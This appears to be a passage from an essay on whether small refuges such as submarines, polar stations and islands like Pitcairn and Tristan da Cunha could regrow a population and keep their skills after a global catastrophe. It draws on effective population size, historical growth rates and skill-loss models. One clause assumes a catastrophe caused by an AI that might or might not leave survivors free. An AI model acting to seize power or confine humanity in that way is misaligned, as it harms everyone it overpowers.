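Hanson suggests that a sperm bank might supply enough genetic variety, but it would hardly help this crew, because having only eight women would limit the effective population size to 32 even with an unlimited number of fathers. Frozen embryos would add variety from outside, but the eight women would still have to carry every pregnancy. If they had six children each, the colony would shrink by more than two-thirds as the original crew died.

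Turchin and Green propose making half of each crew women, which would solve most of this problem and is among their cheapest proposals. Beckstead raises the same concern about government bunkers. The American bunker at Mount Weather was originally for men only.

Most submariners are in their twenties and thirties, so most of the women could still have children. Turchin and Green note that choosing people young enough to start families conflicts with choosing experienced ones, and they suggest a small group of older specialists alongside a younger crew. Antarctic winterers range from their twenties to their sixties. If only seven of the 13 women at the South Pole could still have children, the station's effective size would fall from 35 to about 22.

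### Pitcairn, 1790 to 1856

In January 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship Bounty landed on Pitcairn with six Polynesian men, 12 Polynesian women and a baby girl. They had plenty of land and no enemies nearby.

The mutineers treated the six Polynesian men as servants and took one woman each, which left three women for the Polynesian men. After one mutineer's partner died, the mutineers took another woman from the Polynesian men. In 1793 the Polynesian men killed five mutineers, and by the end of that year all six Polynesian men were dead too. The next year some of the women built a boat to escape, but it capsized.

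The violence continued among the four remaining men. One died after drinking heavily, and two killed another with an axe. By 1800 only one man, John Adams, was still alive, with about ten women and some 20 children.

The colony then grew quickly. An American ship found 35 people there in 1808, and 193 left for Norfolk Island in 1856. The population grew by an average of 3.6 per cent a year, helped by a few newcomers in the 1820s. It did so despite a move to Tahiti in 1831, where disease killed more than a dozen islanders within months before the rest went home.

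Only six of the men who landed in 1790 left descendants. Even if all 12 women also left descendants, the founders' effective population size would have been 16. Yet the anthropologist Harry Shapiro, who studied their descendants in the 1920s and 1930s, found them generally tall and healthy. It probably helped that the founders came from opposite sides of the world and so carried different harmful genetic variants.

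Pitcairn is good evidence that a very small group can grow if its women and children survive. It is also a warning about submarines, which carry far fewer women per man than the mutineers' group had. Submariners are more disciplined than mutineers, and most would not treat their companions as servants, but their discipline might not last.

### A million people in 300 years

Turchin and Green estimate that one crew could, in the best case, have several thousand descendants after 100 years and a million after nearly 300. A group of 100 would have to multiply 10,000 times to reach a million, which requires growth of

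10,000^(1/300) − 1 = 3.1 per cent a year.

A crew of 155 would need to grow by 3.0 per cent a year. At 3.1 per cent a year, with generations of 27 years, the average woman would have to raise about 4.6 children to adulthood. If a third of children died young, she would need to give birth nearly seven times, and so would her female descendants for 11 generations.

Some groups have grown faster than this, but for much less time:

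| Population | Period | Growth a year | Years from 100 people to a million at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori, as modelled by Tomlinson and colleagues | About 1245–1769 | 1.0–1.1% | 840–930 |
| French Canadians | 1763–1961 | 2.2% | 420 |
| Pitcairn islanders | 1808–1856 | 3.6% | 260 |
| Amish in North America | 1900–2024 | 3.6% | 260 |
| Hutterites in North America | 1880–1950 | 4.3% | 220 |

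The Hutterites live in farming communities that share property, and in this period their women had about ten children each. They and the Amish are the best examples of rapid growth over several generations, but they had good land, neighbours to trade with and, later, modern medicine.

The Māori are a closer comparison, because they settled an empty country without outside help. But their population may also have grown unusually fast. In *Modeling the prehistoric Maori population*, Slade, Molloy and Sutton combined skeletal evidence of death rates with fertility estimates, and got a growth rate too low to have populated New Zealand in the time available.

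Three hundred years is therefore possible in theory, but about 900 is a better guess for a group that does well. Hanson is much more pessimistic, allowing up to 20,000 years for humanity to regain its present numbers and productivity. He bases this on ancient farming populations, which doubled only once every thousand years. Other people often already occupied all the good land around those farmers, whereas survivors might have whole continents to themselves if the AI left them free to spread.

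They would need that land within about 75 years if Tristan's population of 216 grew by 3 per cent a year. It would then reach about 1,900, the most that the island's 400 hectares of grazing could feed by the earlier potato estimate.

### Skills that need more people

Hanson doubts that a hundred people could run an industrial society, because industrial skills are so specialised. He points out that a nuclear engineer's skills may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. A submarine crew can operate a reactor, but they can't make its fuel, its pumps or the steel for a new hull. Within a generation or two, their descendants would have to rely on tools they could make themselves.

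Small groups might lose simpler skills as well. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools and ate fish with scales, but stopped doing both several thousand years ago.

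In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original by an amount α, but a few lucky learners do better, and β measures how much the results vary. The average skill holds steady when the number of learners is

N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

For a fairly easy skill (α/β = 5), 83 learners are enough. The number rises to about 600 at a ratio of 7 and about 4,500 at a ratio of 9. These ratios are only examples, since nobody has measured them for real skills such as boatbuilding.

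Henrich's critics doubt that population explains the change. Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment, and that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on climate and food than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that people often learn from their parents rather than from the most skilled person, and that the archaeological evidence for a population effect is weak.

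Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found some support for Henrich's argument in Oceania. Among ten island societies, those with more people generally had more kinds of fishing tools. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, and Tikopia, with about 1,500, had 22. Whatever the cause, neither Tikopians nor Tasmanians needed a large set of tools to survive for thousands of years.

A case from north-west Greenland is more worrying for a tiny refuge. In the early nineteenth century an epidemic struck the Inughuit, a group of perhaps 200 people, and killed many of the older ones. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows and arrows, and went without them for decades, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them. After a global catastrophe, there might be nobody left to teach a refuge's survivors the skills they had lost.

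The books that Turchin and Green want submarines to carry could help. But a manual on sailing or metalwork is a poor substitute for someone who has practised for years, and the first generation might be too busy growing food to try most of what the books describe.

### Families and specialists

Of the small islands in this comparison with regular ships, only Tristan da Cunha has useful numbers of farmers, parents and children. However, its population is ageing, and its school has only a couple of dozen pupils. Pitcairn's residents have the right skills, but hardly any are children. The North Sentinelese presumably include people of all ages and know how to support themselves, as do many uncontacted peoples elsewhere. New Zealand has millions of men and women, so its difficulty would be keeping its technology.

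Submarines and fly-in mines have only adult specialists, most of them men. Nearly all polar stations also have only adult specialists, though with a better balance of men and women. Argentina's Esperanza base is an exception. It has a school, soldiers have brought their families, and several babies were born there in the late 1970s and early 1980s. But the families stay for only about a year, and none of them farm.

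A submarine crew's best chance of having descendants might be to join an island community. Turchin and Green recommend uninhabited islands as bases for refuge submarines, but the only women there would be the few in the mostly male crew. On Tristan, the crew would bring new genes to a closely related community and could learn to farm and fish from the islanders. The islanders would have good reason to be afraid, however, because 147 men arriving in a warship would outnumber the men of the village.

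Separate groups could help each other without living together. Frankham and colleagues note that reconnecting isolated populations can greatly increase their effective size, and even a few marriages between groups per generation would make a difference. Turchin and Green point out that Polynesians kept settling new islands with canoes and simple navigation, but many island communities have since lost those skills. Tristan's traditional longboats have canvas hulls because the island has so little timber. Islanders have sailed them nearly 40 kilometres to Nightingale Island, but the nearest inhabited island, St Helena, is more than 2,400 kilometres away.
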